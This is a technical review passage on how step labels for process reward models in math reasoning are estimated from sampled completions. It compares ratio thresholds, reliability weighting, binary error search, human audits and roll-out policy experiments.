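In practice, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replace p with the share of successes among 16 completions. This estimate works poorly at high η. With η = 15, the label is 0 if no completion succeeds and 0.82 if exactly one does. All 16 completions from step C fail 44% of the time, so its label averages 0.47 instead of 0.80. With η = 2, its label averages 0.12 instead of 0.14.

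Separate reward models were trained on MATH and GSM8K with several values of η and used to choose among sampled solutions. The best value was 1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on the easier GSM8K, and performance dropped at lower and higher values. A developer would therefore have to tune η for each set of problems.

### Dividing by an earlier success rate

A low success rate can come from a bad step or a hard problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, try to separate the two by dividing the estimated success rate after a step by the rate before it. The step gets a label of 1 if the ratio is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. They made this change because many steps with at least one successful completion were wrong.

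Sampling noise is a good reason to accept a step even when the estimated success rate falls by a fifth. If the true rate is 0.5 both before and after a step, and we draw 64 completions at each point, the ratio of the estimated rate after the step to the one before falls below 1 about 46% of the time by chance, but below 0.8 only about one time in ten. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on finding errors, a threshold of 1 did slightly worse than ordinary hard labels, and 0.8 did best of the four thresholds they tried. The scores ranged only from 72.3 to 75.2, so the exact threshold may not matter much.

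One labeling method draws 128 completions per step when the model solves the problem less than 10% of the time from scratch, 32 when it solves it at least 90% of the time, and 64 otherwise. With hard labels, which mark a step correct if any completion succeeds, the labels would measure the value of a stronger policy on hard problems than on easy ones, because more completions give more chances to succeed. With the ratio of the success rate after a step to the rate before it, the number of completions affects only the precision. But the ratio is hard to estimate when both rates are small. If the true rate is 0.05 before and after a step, the estimated ratio still falls below 0.8 about a third of the time with 128 completions at each point.

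Two other methods divide a step's success rate by the success rate at the start of the problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the step's contribution and accepts the step if the ratio is above 0.5. It weights each completion by how predictable its text was to the model, instead of counting all completions equally. *SCAN* caps the ratio at 1 and uses it as a soft label for steps close to the first apparent error.

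Comparing a step's success rate with the rate at the start can hide a bad step that follows good ones. Suppose the success rate begins at 0.2, rises to 0.9 and then drops to 0.3 after a mistake. The mistaken step passes when compared with the start, because the ratio is 1.5, but fails when compared with the previous step, because that ratio is 0.33.

*SCAN* presents the division as a way to make labels from strong and weak completers agree. That would work if the weak completer's success rate were lower by the same factor after every step, but steps A, B and C show how it can fail. Suppose the weak completer solves the addition problem 20% of the time from scratch and the strong one 92%. The weak completer's ratios for A, B and C are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts only A. The strong completer's ratios are 1.03, 0.98 and 0.98, so the same threshold accepts all three. Dividing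 removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, but the ratios still depend on how well each completer handles long additions and repairs slips.

### What one success in sixteen is worth

A hard label treats one success in 16 the same as 16 in 16. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far to trust a label based on only one success. Its data come from VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which contains 565,096 solutions to problems with images and 16 completions for each of the 3.17 million steps in those solutions.

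A step can be called reliable if its true success rate is at least some threshold τ. The true rate is unknown, so it is described with a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. If the distribution before sampling is Beta(a, b), then after K successes in N completions it is Beta(a + K, b + N − K). The chance that the step is unreliable is the share of the updated distribution that lies below τ, and it falls with every additional success.

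For example, suppose τ is 0.25 and the success rate has a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). After one success in 16 completions, the step is unreliable with probability 0.95. After four successes the probability is 0.43, and after eight it is 0.01.

These numbers depend on the starting assumption. If we start from Beta(6, 1), which has about the same average as this dataset's success rate of 0.86, the probability after one success is 0.30 instead of 0.95. "Unreliable" also means only that the completer seldom succeeds, so step C would correctly count as unreliable even though it is sound.

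Li and colleagues use the analysis to choose training data. They score each solution by

(f(1 − f) + 0.05) × R,

where f is the share of its steps with a hard label of 1 and R is the average success rate of those steps. The first factor favours solutions that mix good and bad steps, and the second favours solutions whose good steps have many successes behind them. A solution with three good steps averaging 0.8 and two bad ones scores 0.23. One with only good steps, averaging 0.9, scores 0.045.

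An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the top-scoring 10% of solutions had an F1 score of 65.5 on human-labelled steps, compared with 65.1 when trained on the full dataset and 62.9 on a random 10%. The F1 score balances missed errors against false alarms. A second model needed the top 25% to match full training.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the mixture of good and bad steps. At 25% of the data, selecting by mixture alone gave 64.7, and selecting by the combined score gave 65.5. Selecting by reliability (R) alone gave 62.8, below the 63.4 from random selection. Reliability helped only when the selection already contained enough errors, which are scarce in this dataset because fewer than 4% of the steps have no successful completion.

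A later paper by the same group, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trains the PRM to predict a Beta distribution. The distribution's mean μ serves as the usual score, and its concentration κ is higher when the model is more confident. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), which for a score of 0.5 is 0.25 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 99. Training increases the probability the model assigns to the observed count K out of N.

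The paper objects that ordinary training treats K/N as an exact value. This seems overstated. Cross-entropy against K/N equals the negative log-probability of K successes in N independent attempts, up to a constant and a factor of N, so ordinary training already handles the count correctly. The new model adds κ, which can flag steps whose success rate is hard to predict. When the PRM picked one of 16 solutions, using κ raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the model. But κ concerns the completer's success rate, so a PRM can still give a step like C a low score with high confidence.

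### Using the next step's completions

Labelling a whole solution produces completions after every step, and those after the next step also carry information about the current one. The success rate now is the average of the success rates after each step the completer might write next. If the completer wrote the next step, the label there, y_next, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current success rate too. Sun, Li and colleagues combine the two labels as

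(1 − w) y_now + w y_next.

The variance of y_now is p(1 − p)/N. The variance of y_next is

p(1 − p)/N + (1 − 1/N)V,

where V measures how much the success rate varies with the choice of the next step. The two labels use separate completions, so their errors are independent, and a suitable weight w gives a combined label with less noise than either.

The size of the reduction depends on V. Suppose p is 0.5 and N is 8. If the next step leads to a success rate of 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, the best combination is as precise as about 14 completions. If it leads to 0.9 or 0.1, the combination is only as precise as between nine and ten. The method helps least just before a step that decides the outcome, where an accurate label would be especially useful. In the simulation by Sun, Li and colleagues, eight completions with the method are about as precise as ten without it.

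The combined label is unbiased only if the next step is typical of the completer. In *Math-Shepherd*, other models wrote the solutions, so the average over their next steps may differ from the completer's success rate. Keeping mainly solutions with wrong answers, as *SCAN* does when it labels steps, also breaks the condition because their next steps are worse than average. Sun, Li and colleagues choose w from the same noisy estimates, using a bell-curve approximation, so their implementation does not guarantee an exactly unbiased label either.

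They tested the method with 180,000 solutions and eight completions per step. When a PRM built on a DeepSeek model chose among 32 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. With a PRM built on a Qwen model, accuracy stayed at 29.0% for 32 solutions and rose slightly for 64 or 128. The gains are modest, as one would expect from the equivalent of two extra completions.

### Searching for the first error

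OmegaPRM saves completions in another way, by not labelling every step. Luo and colleagues check the middle of a wrong solution with eight completions, move to the second half if any succeeds and to the first half if none does, and repeat. They cut a solution into about 16 pieces. Searching 16 pieces this way takes four checks, or 32 completions, while labelling every piece takes 128. In general, the number of completions grows with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

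With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labelled steps from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from labelling every step, a 75-fold difference. Binary search accounts for only about a factor of four on solutions of this length. The rest presumably comes from storing the completions and searching those as well, which yields many labels from solutions that share a beginning. These labels are less varied than the same number from separate solutions.

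The search assumes that completions sometimes succeed when they start before the first error and never succeed when they start after it. A completer that repairs errors violates this assumption. Suppose a 16-step solution goes wrong at step 5, and a completer that continues from step 8 still recovers 30% of the time. At least one of eight completions then succeeds with probability 0.94. If one does, the search treats the first eight steps as correct without rechecking them, and places the first error at a later step. A single misleading check can therefore mislabel half the solution, whereas it would affect only one label if every step had its own completions.

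The opposite failure occurs when the steps are correct but the completer rarely reaches the right answer from them. If the first eight steps are correct but the completer succeeds from there only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.66, and the search looks for an error among those correct steps. Luo and colleagues drop problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, which should make both failures rarer. They acknowledge that false positives and negatives remain and that the effect of these errors on the PRM is uncertain.

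Sun, Du and colleagues adapt the search to the problem's difficulty. In 22,000 wrong solutions, they found that the first error tends to come earlier on harder problems, so they start the search nearer the beginning for hard problems and nearer the end for easy ones. They also sample completions from the bare problem until more than ten succeed, then use the total number sampled for the later checks. Together these changes take 64% less computation than checking the steps in order. Their contribution threshold also catches some errors that the completer can repair. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time from scratch but only 30% of the time after an error, the ratio of the two rates is 0.38, and the search correctly turns back to earlier steps.

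Raising N in the original search makes it reject fewer sound prefixes but accept more prefixes that contain errors. If a sound prefix and a prefix with an error both have a 5% success rate under this completer, each passes the check 34% of the time with eight completions and 96% of the time with 64. No number of completions can show which prefix contains the error, because completions from both succeed equally often.

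## Labels checked against human judgement

Someone has to read those two prefixes to find out which one contains the error. Several teams have compared completion labels with human judgements of the same steps. Agreement ranges from about 61% of steps in one audit to 86% in another, partly because the audits used very different proportions of correct and incorrect steps.

### The first audit

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K training problems by hand and had several completers label the same steps. The hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time with LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four completions per step, and 85% of the time with LLaMA2-13B. Older automatic methods, which compare each step with the steps of reference solutions, matched them 61% to 76% of the time.

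With only 160 steps, the 86% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the audit can't show that the 70B model labels more accurately than the 13B one. The figure also doesn't describe the dataset that Wang and colleagues trained on, which has labels from the smaller LLemma-7B and mostly covers harder problems.

Accuracy fell when the number of completions rose above four. Wang and colleagues suspect false positives, meaning wrong steps with a label of 1. In a simple example of this effect, 80% of the steps are sound, and the completer reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a sound step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. Hard labels are then right for 66% of steps with one completion, 91% with four, 89% with eight and 81% with 32. The first few extra completions mostly correct the labels of sound steps whose earlier completions had all failed. After that, nearly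 every sound step has a label of 1, so further completions mostly add false positives.

The cross-entropy between the soft labels and the human labels fell as N, the number of completions per step, grew. Some of that improvement would occur with any completer. If the completer succeeds 30% of the time after a sound step, four completions all fail 24% of the time, which gives the step a label of 0, and cross-entropy penalises that error very heavily. With many completions the label settles near 0.3, which avoids the heavy penalty but is still far from the human label of 1.

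### A completer that has seen the questions

By the same measure, larger completers gave better soft labels, and the completer's training data mattered too. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-70B separately on the GSM8K training set, on the same set without the audited questions, and on MetaMATH, an enlarged version of it. The labels were markedly worse when the completer had not been trained on the audited questions. They conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance.

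Leaving out at most 160 problems from a set of several thousand can hardly make a model worse at arithmetic in general. More likely, the other two completers had learned something about these particular problems from their worked solutions. They are then similar to the reference policy in learning to search, which can look up the correct output, although the completers have only traces of the correct solution in their parameters. In both cases the advantage is limited to the training problems.

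A completer's memory of a solution improves the labels only up to a point. A completer that partly remembers the solution rarely fails after a sound step, so sound steps get high labels. After the slip 8 × 10 = 80 in the cookie problem, it may continue from 80 and reach the wrong answer, 5, which gives the slip a low label. But a completer that has memorised the final answer is useless for labelling, because it can give that answer even after a wrong step.

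The labels also estimate the success value of a solver that has already seen the questions, an advantage it would not have on a new problem. A developer labelling problems outside the completer's training data should expect results closer to those of the completer that had not seen the questions.

### Seven completers on the same steps

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (January 2026), Bin Xie and colleagues made a larger comparison, checking hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models against the human labels on a subset of the PRM800K test set. The paper's standard setting is eight completions per step.

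| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| General 7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| General 14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| General 32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

The models trained for maths did better than the general ones, but size made little difference. The smallest base model had the highest F1, and the 32B model scored below every maths model on both measures. Wang and colleagues' finding that larger completers give better labels therefore doesn't hold for these hard labels. A more capable completer fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong one.

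### Repairing a wrong step

*Athena* (Shuai Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a repair. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130. A weak completer carries on with these factors and gets a fraction. A strong one switches to 19 × 7 when they don't lead to whole numbers, and reaches the right answer, 205. If it does this even once in eight attempts, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1.

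Models that habitually check and revise their own reasoning repair wrong steps more often. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns that this reflection makes completion labels noisier, because a later correction can make a wrong step look right.

Xie and colleagues try to filter out these repairs before computing the label. A second language model checks whether each successful completion explicitly corrects or negates the step under evaluation. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. With a 7B model as the judge, F1 rose for all seven completers, by 3.3 to 16.4 points. The best combination of completer and judge reached an accuracy of 0.71, so about three labels in ten still disagreed with the human ones. The filter also misses repairs made without comment. After the slip in the cookie problem, for example, a completer could just write 96 in place of 80.

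The published scores can also be used to estimate how common each fault was. If the reported F1 is the ordinary score for one class, it must measure how well the labels identify wrong steps. If it measured this for sound steps, the general 7B model's rise from 0.521 to 0.685 would mean that filtering had increased the number of sound steps labelled 1, but the filter can only change labels from 1 to 0.

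Accuracy and F1 together determine the share of all steps that are both wrong and labelled 0. This share is about 40% for the smallest maths model and 22% for the general 32B model. The 32B model missed more wrong steps than the small model, by 17% of the test set, but rejected fewer sound steps, by about 15% of the set. These differences nearly cancel, so the two accuracies are similar.

Skill at maths is probably only part of the explanation. The general models gained the most from the filter, so they may also be more likely to reread a solution and correct it in writing.

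By the same arithmetic, the filter changed about 20% of the general 7B model's labels. Only about two-thirds of those changes agreed with the human annotators, and the rest turned correct labels into wrong ones. These results are less flattering than the paper's description of the filter as "high-precision".

### Failing after a right step

A completer can also fail after a correct step, as the weak completer usually does after step C, the start of the long addition. If all eight completions fail, the step gets a hard label of 0, which is a false negative. Reading the failed completions doesn't show whether the step was correct, because a later mistake is no evidence of an earlier one.

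Xie and colleagues therefore use the PRM itself to correct these labels. They train a PRM on the filtered labels, have it score every training step, and replace a label with the score when the two differ by more than a threshold. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. A sound step whose label is too low by chance probably resembles many sound steps with a label of 1, so the PRM may give it a high score and correct the label.

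Changing labels that disagree with the PRM's scores fixes errors caused by bad luck in sampling, but not errors caused by a consistent bias, such as when the completer fails after nearly every laborious step. In that case the PRM's scores agree with the biased labels, so the labels stay the same.

The evidence for relabelling comes from trained PRMs that Xie and colleagues tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first error, if there was one. The benchmark's F1 score combines how often a PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it accepts a solution without errors. The average F1 was 30.4 for a PRM trained on the original labels, 44.3 after filtering, and 57.4 after both filtering and relabelling. All three PRMs used the same 128,000 solutions.

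These gains are large, but relabelling may not produce them as intended. On the MATH part of the benchmark, it raised accuracy on faulty solutions from 41.9% to 55.2%, but on faultless ones only from 78.5% to 79.8%. If relabelling mainly corrected low labels on sound steps, one would expect false alarms on faultless solutions to fall more clearly.

One of the paper's examples is also hard to interpret. In a base-3 subtraction problem, a PRM trained on the original labels scored a correct conversion 40 out of 100, and a PRM trained on the filtered labels scored it 91. The paper presents the low score as a false negative, but the filter never raises a label, so the improvement must be due to what the second PRM learned from other steps.

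### Choosing problems that suit the completer

*SCAN* relates both faults to how often the completer can solve the problem from scratch. Four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters labelled the ProcessBench solutions, using eight completions per step. The first step with no successful completion counted as the predicted first error. The completers also attempted each problem 16 times from the start, and the paper calls the share of correct answers the completer's "self-confidence".

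The noise ratio was 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It is a stricter measure than Math-Shepherd's 86% accuracy because a single wrong label can put the first error in the wrong place, so these figures look much worse. If each label in a seven-step solution were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, 52% of solutions would contain at least one wrong label.

Completers placed errors too early mostly on problems they seldom solved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B placed errors too late mainly on problems it usually solved, where it could repair the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B did so at all levels of difficulty. On problems the completers usually solved, late predictions tended to miss the true error by only a few steps.

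*SCAN* uses these patterns to clean the labels without a stronger model. It keeps only problems that the completer solves often enough, which removes many early predictions. For solutions with a wrong answer, it gives soft labels to the two steps before the apparent first error, because the real error often lies there. For solutions with a right answer, it treats every step as correct and draws no completions, which saves a lot of computation.

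On ProcessBench, the noise ratio fell to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of this reduction presumably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than labelling them better. Qwen started with less noise than Llama but ended with more, as expected if much of its noise comes from repairs on easy problems, which are the ones *SCAN* keeps.

*SCAN* acknowledges that solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step remain a weakness. Zhang and colleagues count 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, of which only 7 are for GSM8K problems and 259 are for the much harder problems in Omni-MATH. Using only problems the completer can easily solve reduces the risk but also limits what the PRM can learn about harder ones.

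A small manual check suggests that logical and conceptual errors go unnoticed more often than calculation errors. In 60 ProcessBench samples, the PRM trained on *SCAN*'s labels handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Completions reveal an error only if it changes the final answer, which a wrong calculation usually does but an unjustified step may not.

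### Two completers that must agree

To offset the two faults, *Athena* labels each step with one weak and one strong completer and keeps the label only if they agree. Success by the weak completer is good evidence that a step is sound, because it rarely repairs a wrong one, and failure by the strong completer is good evidence that the step is wrong, because it rarely fails after a sound one.

The test used 50 problems from PRM800K, with eight completions per step and hard labels. Labels from Mistral-7B, the weak completer, matched the human labels 78.2% of the time, and those from Qwen2.5-72B, the strong completer, matched 83.4% of the time. When both completers produced the same label, it matched the human label 94.1% of the time.

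These figures also determine how many labels the rule discards. When two right-or-wrong labels differ, exactly one of them is right. If the completers' separate accuracies are a and b, and their accuracy where they agree is c, the share of steps on which they agree is

(a + b − 1) / (2c − 1).

The table applies this to several of the pairs that *Athena* tested. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

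| Pair | Accuracy where they agree | Steps kept | Steps where both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and weak (Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B) | 82.3% | 90% | 16% |
| Strong and strong (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B) | 85.6% | 96% | 14% |
| Weak and strong (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B) | 94.1% | 70% | 4% |
| Weak and strong (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-72B) | 95.2% | 70% | 3% |

If the two strong completers made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 2.5% of steps. Both are actually wrong on 14%, so they mostly make the same mistakes, and adding labels from a similar model helps little. The overlap is good evidence that much of the error comes from the kind of completer and not from chance in sampling, although 50 problems is a small sample.

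Calling every step correct might have scored higher than either completer did alone. In PRM800K as a whole, annotators marked 76% of steps good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. If the 50 problems had the same mix and neutral steps counted as correct, calling every step correct would score 88%. The share of wrong steps also helps explain why *Athena*'s figures are so much higher than those of Xie and colleagues, who used the same dataset. Under the reading of F1 given above, at least 45% of the steps in Xie and colleagues' subset were wrong.

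The agreement rule is also likely to discard a sound step that only a strong completer can finish from, so the PRM is trained on fewer sound but difficult steps. In the addition problem, the rule even keeps the wrong label for the mistaken step B more often than the right label for the sound step C. The strong completer gives both steps a label of 1 almost every time, but the weak one gives a 1 to B more often than to C.

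For training, the team used a 3B and a 72B model that can also read images, and kept about 5,000 samples. When the resulting PRM chose among eight answers on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images, it reached 75.2% accuracy. A PRM trained on 300,000 samples with ordinary completion labels reached 75.5%, so the smaller set was nearly as useful for this purpose.

### When disagreement is not an error

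The comparisons so far treat human judgement as the truth. But Wang and colleagues set out to measure a step's potential to lead to the correct answer. A wrong step that the completer can repair has that potential, so a high label for it is not a mistake. Xie and colleagues instead assume that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not depend on the policy, so any difference between completers' labels is noise. If the target is success value, seven completers can give the same step seven different labels, each accurate for the completer that produced it.

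This defence is stronger for soft labels than for hard labels, which overstate the completer's own chances. Wang and colleagues cite their human audit as a sign that their dataset is high quality, so they too treat step correctness as a relevant standard.

The human standard can also differ between audits. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked labels for a programming task in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*. In this task, a model must find an input that exposes a bug and predict the correct output. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B generated eight completions from each step, and a step counted as good if the success rate stayed at 90% or more of its previous level. Human reviewers changed 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%.

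That is a low rate of disagreement, but the reviewers were correcting existing labels, and people may be inclined to accept a proposed label they can see. The method also includes a filter that requires a judge model to agree with the completion labels, and it is unclear whether the audited labels had already passed it. The 10% therefore can't be compared directly with the results for maths.

An audit against human labels can show how well completion labels replace annotators on a given set of steps, and whether a filter brings the two sets of labels closer. It can't show how accurately the completion labels estimate success value. A developer could test that without annotators by taking a sample of steps, generating several hundred new completions from each with the same completer, and comparing the success rates with the labels. The weak completer's soft label of 0.05 for step C would pass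 this test, even though any annotator would mark the step as correct.

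## Experiments that change the roll-out policy

A label can be accurate for its completer and still be a poor training target, as the theorems on poor reference policies predict. One way to test this is to change only the roll-out policy and compare how well the learner performs after training. Researchers in structured prediction ran such a test in 2015, and researchers working on language models have run several since 2023, usually with less control over the other conditions.

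### Parsers trained with good and bad references

Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on dependency parsing with three reference policies. The optimal policy always takes an action that leads to the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal policy takes the right action when it is obvious and otherwise picks an arbitrary legal one. It was the usual reference for parsers before Goldberg and Nivre worked out the optimal policy. The bad policy always picks an arbitrary legal action.

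Six parsers were trained for each reference policy, one for each combination of roll-in and roll-out policy. The roll-in policy was either the reference or the learned policy, and the roll-out policy was the reference, the learned policy or a coin-flip mixture of the two. Each score is the percentage of words that the trained parser linked to the correct parent word.

| Reference | Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixture roll-out | Learned roll-out |
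|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Learned | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | Learned | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | Learned | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| Optimal | Reference | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Suboptimal | Reference | 83.3 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Bad | Reference | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |

In the first three rows, replacing the optimal reference with the bad one lowers the score by 14.9 points if the reference does all the roll-outs, but by only 1.1 points if the mixture does them.

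The last column of those rows also gives a rough idea of the noise. When the learned policy does both the roll-in and the roll-out, training never uses the reference, so the three scores should be the same, but they differ by 0.7 points. The 0.2-point lead of reference roll-outs over the mixture in the first row could therefore easily be noise, while the mixture's 13.6-point lead in the third row is far too large to be.

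With the bad reference, the mixture also beats the learned policy's own roll-outs by 1.9 points, which is odd because the mixture completes half of the parses with arbitrary choices. One possible reason is that the learned policy changes after every sentence, so the cost of an action under it keeps shifting, while the average cost under an arbitrary policy stays the same.

The lower three rows show the effect of the roll-in. When the prefixes come from the bad reference, no roll-out policy brings the score above 68.7, because the parser is trained on situations quite unlike those it is later used in. With the optimal reference and learned roll-outs, however, reference roll-in scores 1.3 points higher than learned roll-in, which is an exception to Chang and colleagues' conclusion that rolling in with the reference is always bad.

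Math-Shepherd uses fixed generators and a fixed completer, so its setup is most similar to those in the lower rows of the first results column. However, its generators are competent models, very different from a policy that acts arbitrarily.

### Two tasks that hide the effect

Part-of-speech tagging shows almost none of this. With learned roll-in, accuracy was 95.61% with reference roll-outs, 94.13% with the mixture and 94.10% with learned roll-outs. Changing the roll-in changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points. Chang and colleagues used only the optimal reference, because under Hamming loss any fixed reference gives the same differences in cost. Tagging therefore can't show the harm a bad reference does. The results do suggest that learned roll-outs give worse cost estimates here than roll-outs with a fixed policy, presumably because the learned policy's later tags change with the earlier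 ones.

SEARN scored higher than LOLS on tagging (94.88% against 94.13%), contrary to the paper's claim that LOLS significantly outperforms SEARN on all tasks. LOLS did outperform SEARN by a wide margin on parsing, where SEARN scored 84.0, 81.1 and 63.4 with the three references.

The third task was to sort network connections into five classes, some of which were attacks, with a different cost for each mistake. The learner reaches a class by repeatedly choosing one half of the remaining classes. With learned roll-in, the average cost was 0.266 or 0.267 for every roll-out policy, even when the reference policy was bad. Reaching a class takes at most three decisions, and the last one needs no roll-out, which may limit the harm a bad roll-out policy can do.

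With bad roll-in, however, the cost was 1.67 with reference roll-outs and 0.316 with learned ones. So the only evidence that bad roll-outs hurt a learner that writes its own prefixes comes from parsing. Step-by-step maths solutions are more like parsing than like the other two tasks, because they involve many decisions and the effect of each depends on what follows.

### A guide model that finishes the text

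In the 2023 study by Jonathan Chang and colleagues, the guide was the learner's starting model, and the learner soon surpassed it during training. The guide therefore corresponds to a suboptimal reference.

The study allows two fairly clean comparisons. PPO and PPO++ differ in the roll-in, and PPO++ and AggreVaTeD differ mainly in the roll-out.

The table gives one measure for each task. For film reviews, it is a classifier's rating of how positive the text is, from 0 to 1. For sentences built from a given set of words, it is SPICE, which compares the content of a sentence with that of human-written ones. For summaries, it is how often another language model preferred the summary to a reference summary that people had liked.

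| Method | What the guide does | Reviews | Sentences | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.55 | 31.73 | 44.3% |
| PPO | Nothing | 0.97 | 32.61 | 54.3% |
| PPO++ | Some roll-ins | 0.97 | 32.75 | 55.0% |
| AggreVaTeD | Some roll-ins, all roll-outs | 0.95 | 32.44 | 49.0% |
| LOLS | Shares the roll-outs with the learner | 0.93 | 32.80 | – |
| D²LOLS | AggreVaTeD first, then PPO++ | 0.97 | 32.83 | – |

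For summaries, letting the guide write some prefixes raised the win rate by 0.8 points, and then letting the guide do the roll-outs lowered the win rate by 6.0 points. The learner still beat the starting model by 4.7 points, so it could improve on the guide using only the guide's roll-outs, though it improved more with its own. The order stayed the same when each trained model wrote eight summaries and a reward model chose among them, with PPO++ at 60.3%, PPO at 57.5% and AggreVaTeD at 54.1%.

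The summarization results come from a single training run. The other two tasks had three runs each, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. For example, PPO++ scored 32.75 on the sentence task with a standard deviation of 0.21, so its lead over PPO's 32.61 could easily be chance. D²LOLS has a clearer lead, with a score of 32.83 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

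Sharing the roll-outs between the guide and the learner worked best for parsing but was less reliable here. On the reviews, LOLS had the lowest average rating and the largest variation. Jonathan Chang and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the two roll-out policies, which also weakens LOLS's guarantee. D²LOLS avoids the conflict by using the guide first and the learner afterwards.

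Guide roll-outs did have one advantage on prompts that required more than three words to appear in one sentence. Every method did worse on these prompts, but performance dropped less for the three methods that used guide roll-outs than for the starting model. All the experiments used the same weak guide, so they can't show whether a stronger one would have given better evaluations.

### Provers for three sizes of Gemma

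Setlur and colleagues varied the strength of the roll-out policy. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and used each as both a base model, which writes the solutions, and a prover. A beam search kept 16 partial solutions at a time and ranked the candidate steps by Q^π + α A^μ, where π is the base model and μ is the prover.

The 9B prover worked best for the 2B model, and the 27B prover worked best for the 9B model. For the 27B model, the 9B prover worked better than the 27B model itself. Setlur and colleagues say this is because the weaker model can distinguish between steps from which the 27B model would succeed anyway.

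Changing the prover in this experiment changed the prefixes as well as the roll-outs, because each prover also wrote the solutions from which Setlur and colleagues collected the training labels for its verifier. A verifier trained on the 27B model's prefixes might score the 2B model's steps badly even if its labels were excellent. However, this problem can't explain why the 27B model did better with the 9B prover than with the 27B prover, whose prefixes suited it better. Another possible explanation is that every verifier was a fine-tuned 9B model, which might predict a 9B prover's success more easily. But the 9B base model did better with the 27B prover, which counts against this explanation.

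### Best-of-K provers and what they add

For the 2B model, Setlur and colleagues also tried Best-of-K provers, with K from 2 to 32. Best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam size they tested, while Best-of-2 and Best-of-32 did worse.

The Best-of-K provers' values were calculated from the base model's predicted success values, without any extra completions. A Best-of-4 prover therefore changes the scale of the base model's values but adds no information about a step.

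This can still matter a great deal to a search, because Best-of-4 makes the search favour progress on difficult prefixes and nearly ignore small gains on prefixes that are already likely to succeed. The best K depends on how difficult the problems are for the base model, so 4 may not be a good choice for other models or problems.

With the Best-of-4 prover, beam search was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The savings in computation are less certain because the abstract gives a factor of 1.5 to 5, whereas the results section gives 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest.

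Part of this gain comes from searching step by step, which best-of-N does not do. Two further comparisons help separate the causes. When the new verifier only ranked finished solutions from the 9B model, it was about 4% more accurate than the ORM. Adding the advantage to the base model's success values made beam search eight times as efficient as using those values alone.

### A weak prover in reinforcement learning

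Setlur and colleagues then used the same kind of score as a reward for training 2B and 9B models. As provers, they used the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models from before this training. The 2B prover gave the best results for both learners.

Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with rewards for final answers alone, and training needed about one-sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The fixed verifiers continued to help even after both learners became better than their provers, which happened within a few updates.

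This seems to conflict with the summarisation results, where roll-outs by a weaker guide limited the learner's performance. But AggreVaTeD replaced the learner's own values with the guide's, whereas Setlur and colleagues added the prover's advantage to the reward for the final answer.

Their reward is in fact close to a LOLS mixture. Since A^μ and Q^μ differ only by a constant at any one prefix, the score Q^π + α A^μ ranks steps in the same way as

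(1 − β) Q^π + β Q^μ, with β = α/(1 + α).

The best weights were α = 5 for the 2B learner and α = 3 for the 9B learner. These correspond to choosing the prover for each roll-out with probability 83% and 75%, respectively. Since the learner writes the prefixes during training, the method has the same combination of learned roll-in and mixed roll-out that did well in parsing.

The benefit was largest where the learner needed to find new solutions. Given up to 128 attempts at a problem, the 2B model was over 7% more likely to get at least one right after training with the prover. Training on final answers alone left the model worse than its fine-tuned starting point at 64 attempts or more, probably because its attempts had become too similar.

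The clearest evidence on how strong a prover should be comes from an artificial task. A small model writes ten tokens and earns a reward only if they contain a hidden five-token sequence. Setlur and colleagues set the prover's strength with a number γ, which controls how likely the prover is to write the next correct token. They estimated the values from over 100 roll-outs, so estimation errors had little effect.

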